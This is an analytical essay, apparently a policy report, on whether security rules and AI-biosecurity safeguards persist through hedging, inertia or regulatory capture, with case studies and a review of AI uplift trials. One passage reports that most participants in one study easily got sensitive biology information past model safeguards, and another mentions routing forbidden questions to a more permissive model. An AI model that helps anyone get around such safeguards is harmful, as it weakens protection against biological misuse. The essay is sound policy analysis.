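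A better reply is that recent deaths are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. An analyst who expects one attack costing $500 billion every 30 years would still reject the spending as a whole, because it would be justified only if such an attack would otherwise happen every three years. She could accept a measure that cost a hundredth as much and removed a twentieth of that risk. Mueller and Stewart concede that particular measures may pay for themselves, but their totals don't show which ones. Their yearly figure also covers the whole increase in spending, including equipment and buildings whose cost repeal would not recover.

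The analysis also leaves open why wasteful rules survive, and some have been dropped or relaxed. By 2014 American airports again allowed passengers to carry short scissors and no longer asked for identification at the gate for domestic flights. A 2013 attempt to relax the rules on sharp objects further was less successful. The successful changes were small, but they show that officials could often overcome inertia in airport security when they tried.

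### The charge against AI developers

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the most cautious of the large AI developers, of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups.

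Sacks's charge covers AI regulation in general, but his argument is easiest to make about biological risk. A filter that checks every request works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make anyone keep the filter on. If a law required every capable model to have a working filter for biology, a company with an open-weight model could comply only by giving up open release. Anthropic already has such a filter and puts the computing overhead of its latest design at about 1%. The law would thus barely burden one kind of company while ending another's way of doing business, which is what one would expect of a captured rule.

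Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the White House, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He said Anthropic was using fear of AI to win rules that it alone could easily meet, at the expense of startups and open-source models. He compared an agency that approves models to the offices that issue American driving licences, and said it would create long waits and handicap the United States against China. His underlying objection is that powerful AI is too dangerous to leave in a few hands, and he takes Amodei to think that spreading it widely is too dangerous.

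Anthropic has denied the charge throughout. Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei also rebutted it and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. In August 2026 Amodei gave a more detailed answer, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

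The exemptions answer only part of the charge, because they protect startups but not a large company that spends heavily on training and then releases the weights, which is the kind of open rival most likely to take Anthropic's customers. The effect on such a company depends on what Amodei's "room" would include. A duty to test a model for biological risk before release would leave a good deal of room, but a duty to monitor every user would leave none. Limits on pathogen data would apply to open and closed developers alike, and screening DNA orders would not affect open models. Someone who suspects Anthropic's motives should therefore look hardest at proposals about filters and monitoring.

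Restrictions that a company imposes only on itself are poor evidence of capture, because they drive some customers to less restricted services, as when the platform routed forbidden questions to a more permissive model. A sceptic can answer that a voluntary safeguard may be the first step toward a legal one, since a company that already filters can tell legislators that filtering is practical. That is possible, and it would give rivals a reason to examine the eventual law closely, but it doesn't show that the company adopted the safeguard for that purpose.

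The charge of capture is unproven by the standard of Carpenter and Moss. Anthropic has acted openly to influence regulation and has an obvious motive, but critics have not shown that a biological-risk rule has moved away from the public interest, or that Anthropic meant it to. Amodei's account of his intentions does not settle the matter, since a company bent on capture would say much the same. Sacks's side has a motive too, though it is no more proof of capture than Anthropic's is. Investors in AI companies may profit if rules never arrive, and if they got a justified rule blocked for that reason, it would be corrosive capture.

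Kahn, a journalist, thinks that even a rule that favours large firms may be worth having. San Francisco's food regulations are probably easier on chains than on family restaurants, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and safer food. In the inequality, the chains' advantage is a small C compared with a large B − K. The comparison is less reassuring for open-weight models, because a small restaurant can comply by installing a second sink, but the developer of an open model cannot install a filter that users are unable to remove.

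### Neutral regulators that look captured

An agency may favour large companies without any of them having captured it. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that an agency's actions can match an industry's wishes for several other reasons, including a coincidence between the industry's interest and the public's. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, long a standard example of capture by the existing stations. The study found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, and they had little need to, since listeners and equipment makers also supported the decision.

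Two theoretical results suggest that regulators can appear to favour industry without being captured. Carpenter's earlier work on how agencies approve products showed that large firms can come out ahead even when the regulator is not captured. Nolan McCarty, a contributor to the same volume, modelled regulators who depend on the firms they oversee for specialised information. These regulators may seem to favour the industry even while pursuing the public interest, and the public may still be better off than if the activity were banned or left unregulated.

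AI and biology fit McCarty's model closely. The developers hold the most capable models, the records of what users ask and much of the testing expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic may also put twice as much money into Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab as the government does. Both an honest official there and a captured one would depend on the companies' data and would probably reach conclusions close to theirs on many questions. Even a scrupulous regulator would probably assess a firm that has submitted biological tests for years faster than a newcomer, and critics would see favouritism in the approval times.

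Sceptics can fairly reply that this argument is nearly as convenient for a rule's defenders as the argument about the unseen attacker was. An industry that had captured its regulator would also say that the regulator needed its expertise. McCarty's model shows that such dependence can be innocent, but innocent dependence does not make the companies' estimates more accurate. If a company overstates p, an official who relies on it in good faith will keep the rule too long, and the public loses as much as it would if the official were corrupt.

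## How to tell the explanations apart, with three past cases

To tell whether officials are weighing a rule, neglecting it or serving an industry, outsiders need facts that are much more likely under one explanation than under the others. The facts people cite most often are that the rule has lasted for decades without an attack and that it makes money for whoever sells the required equipment. Both can be true under any of the three explanations, which is why Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of deliberate action before anyone alleges capture.

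### Six observations that help

The most direct evidence is spending on studies whose results could lead officials to end the rule. Officials who keep a rule at a net loss in case the threat assessment is wrong have a reason to order such studies, because the losses continue every year while they remain unsure. Officials who have forgotten the rule have no reason to order a study, and a company that profits from the rule has a reason to prevent one.

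A relaxation condition is an advance statement of what someone would have to show before officials loosened a rule. Officials who expect to learn more lose almost nothing by writing one, because it describes what they would do anyway. Firms that want the rule to last would rather not have one, and officials who never think about the rule's end will not write one. The condition has to be specific enough for someone to meet. "When the threat has passed" is too vague, because a supporter of the rule can always say that it hasn't. Even careful officials may leave conditions out of an emergency rule, so the first review is also worth checking for added conditions.

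Officials who follow the evidence loosen a rule when the estimated threat falls and tighten it when the estimate rises. Those who mainly fear blame tighten quickly and loosen slowly or never, because the public blames them for an attack but seldom for wasted time. Officials who follow the evidence can also reasonably tighten faster than they loosen, because delay in tightening can cost more. In the example of the one-year wait, a week's delay in dropping the rule costs about $200,000 when the yearly chance of attack is 0.08%, while a week without the rule costs about $2 million when the chance is 0.3%. A high reinstatement cost is also a good reason to want a lower estimate before dropping a rule. A difference in the evidence demanded is suspicious when these costs cannot explain it, such as when an agency tightens on one modelling study but wants ten years of data before it loosens.

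Offering a cheaper substitute is a way to test why a rule persists, even when people disagree about the threat. If a new scanner stops as many attacks as an old procedure at half the cost, it is the better choice whether the yearly chance of attack is 1% or 0.01%, so doubt about the threat, the usual defence of an old rule, is no reason to refuse it. Officials may have other reasons, such as the expense of switching or a suspicion that the scanner doesn't work, but they can test a scanner. If inertia keeps the old rule in place, we would expect nobody to take up the substitute, and if capture does, we would expect the old procedure's supplier to fight it. The same reasoning applies to a narrower rule that exempts people or materials that pose almost no risk.

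Changes in cost also help tell the explanations apart. If the yearly cost in the running example rises from $50 million to $150 million, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and officials who were right to keep the rule at a probability of 0.2% should now drop it. Under inertia, the rule stays the same whatever it costs. Outsiders need a record of costs to apply this test, and many agencies keep none. The lack of a record is itself weak evidence of inertia, since officials weighing the rule would want the figure.

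Finally, it matters who asks to keep the rule and what they would lose without it. Capture becomes more likely if the only people defending the rule sell the equipment it requires, and inertia becomes more likely if nobody defends it. Support is most persuasive when it comes from people who bear the rule's burden.

An agency can do badly on all six observations and still have a rule whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The observations show whether anyone has been checking the rule, and so how far to trust the agency when it says it is keeping the rule only until better evidence arrives.

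### Combining observations that disagree

An agency may do well on one observation and badly on another. Probability theory gives a way to combine them. For each observation,

new odds = old odds × (its chance under hedging ÷ its chance under inertia)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of hedging agencies would fund a study that could end the rule, against 20% of inert ones. Learning that an agency has funded one multiplies the odds of hedging by 3. Suppose also that 10% of hedging agencies would ignore a cheap substitute, against 50% of inert ones. Learning that the agency has ignored one divides the odds by 5. Together they give

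(60 ÷ 20) × (10 ÷ 50) = 0.6

or 0.6 to 1, which slightly favours inertia. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance of hedging at about 38%.

The same calculation can include capture. A captured agency might fund such a study 10% of the time and ignore a cheap substitute 70% of the time.

| | Hedging | Inertia | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds a study that could end the rule | 60% | 20% | 10% |
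| Ignores a cheap substitute | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Does both | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Probability, if all three began equal | 26% | 43% | 30% |

The last two rows assume the observations are independent, which they may not be. An agency that is paying for a study might reasonably put off buying new equipment until the study reports. If 30% of hedging agencies with a study under way would ignore the substitute, the chance of seeing both observations is 18% under hedging and 10% under inertia. The odds are then 1.8 to 1 for hedging, which reverses the conclusion.

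The percentages are guesses, so the method works best when people who disagree about a rule write down their own numbers before they look at its history. They may reach the same conclusion anyway. If they don't, they can see which number is causing the disagreement.

### Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, usually inside a bacterium. Some worried that a harmless organism might accidentally become highly infectious. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how a National Academy of Sciences panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and how about 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their report into guidelines in June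 1976.

The guidelines dealt with accidents, not attacks, but the same question applies to them because NIH wrote them for a danger that soon looked much smaller. They combined physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, with biological containment, the use of host organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Only researchers with NIH funding had to follow them, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

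Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he wrote that the molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, was to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH's advisory committee started on a new version in January 1977. That June, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria, and specialists in viruses and plant diseases later met to discuss the containment levels that critics had challenged.

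Even so, the new guidelines did not take effect until January 1979, and until then the old ones were "practically frozen", in Fredrickson's words. Procedure caused the delay, not inertia, since NIH was reviewing the guidelines for most of those 30 months. Fredrickson had left a formal method of revision out of the old guidelines, partly because he feared that rigid procedures would prevent quick changes. Opponents of the research then made the lack of due process their main complaint. NIH held a two-day hearing in December 1977, the health department's lawyers held another in September 1978, and officials worked through 170 letters.

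In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. A separate suit tried to block the Rowe-Martin study, an experiment meant to measure the risk of that research. NIH defended the study, and in March 1978 the court refused to stop it. So the agency was trying to find out whether its own rule was necessary, and outsiders were trying to stop it from doing so.

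The 1979 version included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and for abolishing them once they were no longer needed. NIH then loosened them repeatedly, as Johnson records.

| Guidelines published | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Many experiments exempt, lower containment for others, a standing procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, and many researchers notify only a local committee |
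| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host organisms, simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | Further revision, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption released most of the field.

Expert review and experience seem to have influenced the guidelines more than any single experiment. The National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the easing of the rules for K-12 to a growing realisation that the feared hazards were absent. NIH proposed a general programme of risk assessment only in April 1979, after the first large loosening of the guidelines. Fredrickson names the Rowe-Martin study but doesn't give its results, so his account doesn't show how much those results mattered.

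The advisory committee's history is some evidence against corrosive capture. The scientists who advised NIH did come from the field that the guidelines restricted, and the 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local committees that reviewed the experiments. But in December 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory. If the scientists had captured the committee, the voluntary code would probably have won more support.

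NIH also responded to the burden its rules placed on researchers. They particularly resented needing federal approval for every change to a project, and from 1980 many of them only had to notify a local committee instead, which was less work. Scientists had at first rejected local control because they did not want colleagues second-guessing their experiments. Most of those who pressed for tighter control were environmental groups with no obvious financial stake.

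With the invented percentages, the study multiplies the odds of hedging by 3. Adopting a substitute multiplies them by 1.8, since 90% of hedging agencies would do it, compared with 50% of inert ones. The two together favor hedging by 5.4 to 1. Adopting a substitute is weaker evidence than ignoring one, because even an inert agency would adopt a convenient substitute about half the time.

The guidelines still exist. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* exempts work that the director, after taking advice and public comment, finds to pose no significant risk. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt unless the DNA comes from the two most dangerous groups of pathogens. NIH has thus narrowed the guidelines to the experiments it still considers risky and has never used its power to abolish them.

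### The select agent list, 2002 to 2025

In 2002 Congress ordered the health and agriculture departments to list the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat, and to review the lists at least every two years. Laboratories that hold a listed agent, known as a select agent, must register and follow strict security and transfer rules. The law requires officials to consider criteria including how an agent spreads and whether treatments exist. These criteria work as relaxation conditions, although the law sets no numerical threshold for removing an agent from the list.

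The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the latest removals, which took effect on 16 January 2025. Three are species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause the livestock disease brucellosis and sometimes infect people. The others are African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, which attacks plants. In the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the health department justified removing *Brucella* on the grounds that infections are rarely fatal, rarely spread between people and can be treated. In *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) accepted that African horse sickness is deadly to horses, but thought terrorists unlikely to use a virus that can spread only through insects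 or similar carriers.

The burden on research was also a factor. A 2018 law requires the agriculture department to consider whether listing an agent substantially harms research on the disease, and whether that harm substantially outweighs the risk of leaving the agent off the list. According to APHIS, the rules had effectively prohibited vaccine trials in which animals infect one another naturally. APHIS also says that few couriers would carry samples, so many laboratories could not afford to share them. *Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever, came off the list in 2012, and APHIS says that more research and public outreach followed.

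The reviews were slow, however. The fourth had already proposed removing two of the three *Brucella* species, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*. The agencies asked for public comments again in March 2020. Of the 335 that the health department received, 325 supported removing at least one species and two supported keeping them. A committee finished reviewing the comments that December, but the formal proposal did not appear until January 2024. The covid-19 pandemic may explain some of the delay, but nearly five years passed between the request for comments and the removal, and by then most of the research APHIS cited on the three species was at least seven years old.

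The compulsory two-year review therefore did not produce a decision every two years. APHIS says that it began this review within two years of completing the last one. If the two years are counted that way, a review can take five years and the next one can start two years after it ends.

Tightening the rules could take less time. The health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and covid-19 viruses in November 2021, more than a year before it published the final rule on them. It also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the category with the strictest security, although nine of the ten commenters opposed this. The move added little burden because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and had the necessary measures in place. When three commenters asked the department to remove the more severe form of monkeypox virus, it replied that it would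 need more data. The comparison isn't exact, since the hybrids were new and *Brucella* was not, but it suggests that officials wanted more evidence and more time to loosen rules than to tighten them.

One decision in the same document is an unusually clear case of a restriction outlasting its threat assessment. The department concluded that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin do not meet the Tier 1 standard, because outbreaks are unlikely and the bacteria pose no great risk of causing mass casualties through misuse. It kept them in Tier 1 anyway. The toxin remains in Tier 1, so if the bacteria had been removed, laboratories that work with both would have had to apply two sets of rules, sometimes within one experiment. If that is right, dropping the stricter rule for the bacteria would have saved little and might have added work, so keeping it added little burden. Some of those who wanted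 to keep the rule made this argument on behalf of registered laboratories, which have to follow it. But nine of the 14 commenters favoured removing the bacteria from Tier 1, the department gave no figures, and one of its reasons was that a single standard made its own inspections easier.

Studies could also lead to looser rules. The Department of Homeland Security modelled attacks with various toxins, and the results suggested that the limit for conotoxins, poisons first found in sea snails, was stricter than the limits for comparably deadly toxins. The health department doubled the amount of conotoxins that a laboratory can hold without registering, from 100 to 200 milligrams. By contrast, the listing of *Brucella* held back research on it.

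Capture is a poor explanation of the delay over *Brucella*. In 2024 the health department received no comments asking to keep the three species on the list. APHIS received two that opposed removing one or more of them, one about the safety of veterinary staff and the other claiming that one of the diseases was invented. Ranchers, researchers and state veterinarians, who bore the cost of the rules, had asked for removal for years. Laboratories will still have safety recommendations and $150 movement permits, and officials could have relied on this cheaper protection earlier.

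### Shoes at the airport, 2006 to 2025

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. American airports began requiring passengers to take off their shoes for screening in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the requirement on 8 July 2025.

*Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reports that Noem credited better technology and several layers of screening, and said that officials had evaluated the equipment at each airport and were "fully confident" in it. She did not say that fewer people now wanted to bomb aircraft. *The airport security revolution gathers pace* (Santana, 2025) adds that a pilot programme had shown the equipment to be good enough. The Transportation Security Administration's official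 announcement, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more hospitality and shorter waits.

In the terms of the keep-or-drop rule, Noem was claiming that r had fallen, since scanners would now catch most of what removing shoes had caught. The shoe rule is therefore a case of officials adopting a substitute, and it gives no evidence of how they respond to a lower threat assessment. The rule had also been narrower for some time, because members of PreCheck, a paid programme with faster screening, could keep their shoes on. This gave travellers a reason to join the government's own programme. None of these accounts offers evidence that officials kept the rule for that reason, and Noem argued that PreCheck was still worth having without it.

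There is serious doubt that the substitute worked. The department's inspector general sent undercover testers through checkpoints and found, in a classified report, that the scanners could not effectively screen shoes, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department limited access to one key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The final report came out on 1 November 2025. Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all the report's recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

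If the agency ended the rule because the scanners were good enough, it should have wanted to know that they might not be. The department kept the finding from the people who run the scanners. That counts against the idea that Noem weighed the evidence carefully, just as refusing a study counts against officials who keep a rule. The repeal could still have been right, because the time it saved every traveller may have outweighed the risk from imperfect scanners.

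In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded the rule's return. She would lose no money without it, but an opposition politician gains by embarrassing the administration. Her argument deserves weight mainly because it draws on the inspector general's tests. The TSA had not restored the rule by September 2026, when its administrator, David Cummins, told a reporter that the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats, according to CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*. Waiting will not settle the dispute soon, because at the attempt rates in the deterrence example, 14 quiet months after repeal would shift the odds against deterrence by only about 1.4 to 1.

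### Scores for the three cases

| Observation | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Select agent list | Shoe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported studies that could end the rule | Yes | Partly | Partly (a pilot) |
| Wrote relaxation conditions beforehand | Not in 1976, yes from 1978 | Yes, in general terms | Too thin |
| Loosened as readily as it tightened | Too thin | No | Too thin |
| Took up a cheaper or narrower substitute | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes, but a doubtful one |
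| Followed changes in cost | Yes | Partly | Too thin |
| Supporters had no obvious financial stake | Yes | Yes, though there were few | Too thin before 2025 |

NIH behaved most like an agency that was weighing its rule. NIH has one blank score because Johnson's chronology, which stops in 1982, contains no bad news that would have tested whether NIH tightened the rule as readily as it loosened it. The select agent list looks like a rule that officials reviewed but were slow to loosen. Neither case has figures for yearly costs, so the scores in that row are based on complaints and officials' descriptions.

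The shoe rule is too poorly documented to score as a whole. Public accounts cover why it began and ended, but little of the 19 years between. Officials may have reviewed it every year and concluded from secret tests that the scanners were not ready, a conclusion the later audit would support. They may equally have left it alone until a secretary wanted a popular announcement. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need the dates and results of earlier scanner tests and the TSA's decision after each.

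## AI-bio restrictions so far: the threat evidence and the changes made

NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines after specialists concluded that the danger was smaller than they had first feared. AI-bio restrictions have not reached that point, because most of the evidence published since 2025 has raised estimates of the threat. The main exception is the novice trial, which anyone who wants looser restrictions can cite. How well it supports their case depends on what the researchers measured and how the result fits with the other evidence.

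### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the relevant laboratory skills. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a set of tasks for four hours a day, without written protocols or a teacher. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

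The trial is more useful for decisions about classifiers because it shows what beginners did with the models when no classifiers were in place.

On the main measure, five people in the internet group finished, against four in the AI group. Most of the other results slightly favoured the AI group. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and met that standard (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step.

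The pooled statistical model that put the uplift on the core sequence at about 1.3 also estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success. The researchers added this analysis because the completion rates were so low, and it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

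Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. The heaviest users of the models did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked something that beginners need or whether beginners did not know how to get it from them.

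The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. A null result suits its members, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. This left little room to bias the result.

### Tests on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four.

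The comparison with experts probably overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI, so the results for those questions depend on very few people. Although some participants already had experience of testing language models, the models alone often scored higher than the people using them, so a more skilful user might have gained more.

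Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. If that were true of every safeguard, r in the keep-or-drop rule would be close to zero. But the figure is self-reported, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's stricter classifiers. It is better evidence about the ordinary refusals of early 2025 than about the filters companies have added since.

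Participants in both studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the gap between 1.4 and 4.16 is not due to newer models. It probably comes from the kind of task. A test question states a problem precisely and has a known answer, while a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the advice is any good and carry it out by hand. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group asked for the right ones no more often than the internet group did.

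SecureBio tracks how models do on several such tests. Its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* combines the scores into one figure, the Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Refusals count against a model, so some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions. The index therefore understates what those models could do without safeguards.

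The index has the same limitation as the study by Zhang and colleagues, which SecureBio staff helped write. A reader commenting under the post asks how anyone would show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests. SecureBio's staff partly concede the point. They write that harm in biology requires physical work, so they expect dangerous ability to emerge along a spectrum and not at a single clear line.

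### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies have to set thresholds on that spectrum to decide which safeguards to use, and Anthropic sets two. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two names refer to one model. The public gets it as Fable 5, with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, and a few vetted partners get it as Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

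In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities partly as a precaution. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons. By September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities. It again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

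Outsiders have two reasons to be cautious about the CB-2 verdict. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, so Anthropic had added none for the stronger models that followed. The threshold may also have moved, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks company policies, reports that CB-2 once described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

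ConductAtlas has only medium confidence in its reading. If it is right, the change came shortly before the first model for which Anthropic found the question hard. A model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might already have crossed the older threshold. The timing is not evidence of motive, but "CB-2 not reached" in September may not mean what it would have meant a year earlier.

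### Why a null result for old models did not lower the assessment

A threat assessment concerns attacks that people might attempt in the coming year, with the models they will have then. Hong and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 and published their results in February 2026. Companies had released several stronger models by the following autumn.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the trial can lower one estimate while the threat goes on rising. Before the trial, an analyst accepts the forecasters' implied uplift of 2.25 for mid-2025 models and expects each new generation to raise uplift by half. For models two generations later she therefore expects

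2.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

After the trial she replaces 2.25 with 1.4, which lowers her estimate for any given model by 38%. But her estimate for the later models, which are now on sale, is about 3.2. They worry her more than the 2025 models did before the trial, when her estimate for those was 2.25.

Her conclusion depends on the growth she assumes. If each generation adds less than about 27%, her estimate for the current models is below the 2.25 she started with. People who think the beginners were held back by their lack of hands-on skill will expect almost no growth, while people who think the models' wrong advice held them back will expect a lot. The transcript review by SecureBio and RAND supports the second view, but it covers only one group of beginners.

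The trial also did not measure help to well-resourced attackers, the danger that worried Anthropic most by June. For novices, Anthropic had adopted its safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed, and the trial's result does not rule this out either, since its range still includes a doubling.

### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can reply that if companies tighten restrictions whenever they cannot exclude a danger, almost every study will be too small to get those restrictions lifted. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials, in which novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, contributed to the stricter treatment of Claude Opus 4. They also write that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. So the safeguards were introduced partly because of paper exercises, and they stayed in place after a laboratory trial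 with 153 people.

The age of the models raises a similar difficulty. The paper came out six months after the trial ended. If companies release a new model every few months, defenders of the restrictions can dismiss every reassuring trial as out of date by the time it is published.

Part of the trial's result carries over to new models. The beginners had models that beat most specialists on written tests, but their success rate was perhaps 1.4 times that of beginners without them. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of danger than people assumed before 2026, and analysts should give the rising index less weight. They should still give it some weight, because a model that makes fewer mistakes could close some of the gap between test scores and practical success.

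Other sceptics argue that few people want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer adds that those few rarely have the expertise, and that the direst warnings rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems. Even Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which warns about AI systems that act on their own, states that there is no public evidence of such a system starting a biological-weapons project.

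These points lower p for every kind of attacker, with or without AI, so they support a low starting estimate. They don't show that the estimate has fallen since companies and governments wrote the restrictions. A sceptic who thought in 2024 that the chance of an attack was 0.01%, and still thinks so, has the same good reason to oppose the restrictions as before.

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stricter biological safeguards in 2025 without claiming to know that they were necessary. Anthropic's tests before it released Claude Opus 4 in May included novice trials, expert probing for dangerous help, and attempts to evade DNA screening, according to a summary of the company's *System card*. In July OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, into its "High" category for biology. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it was doing so as a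 precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions look sincere because the companies bore the burden themselves, using up computing power and frustrating some customers. They also set a low bar for tightening restrictions, so it is more important that a company says in advance what would persuade it to loosen them. Anthropic had said it would reconsider if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold, but it has since moved in the opposite direction on CB-1.

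### Washington repeals a reporting duty and rewrites the DNA rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a relatively small biological model can be powerful in its field.

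President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later, a second order justified the change on the grounds that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation. Neither order claimed that biological models had become less dangerous. The duty only required reports, so the government lost information more than protection when it was repealed. In terms of the waiting argument, officials gave up a cheap way to learn which models might need a restriction, and they published no figure for what the duty had cost.

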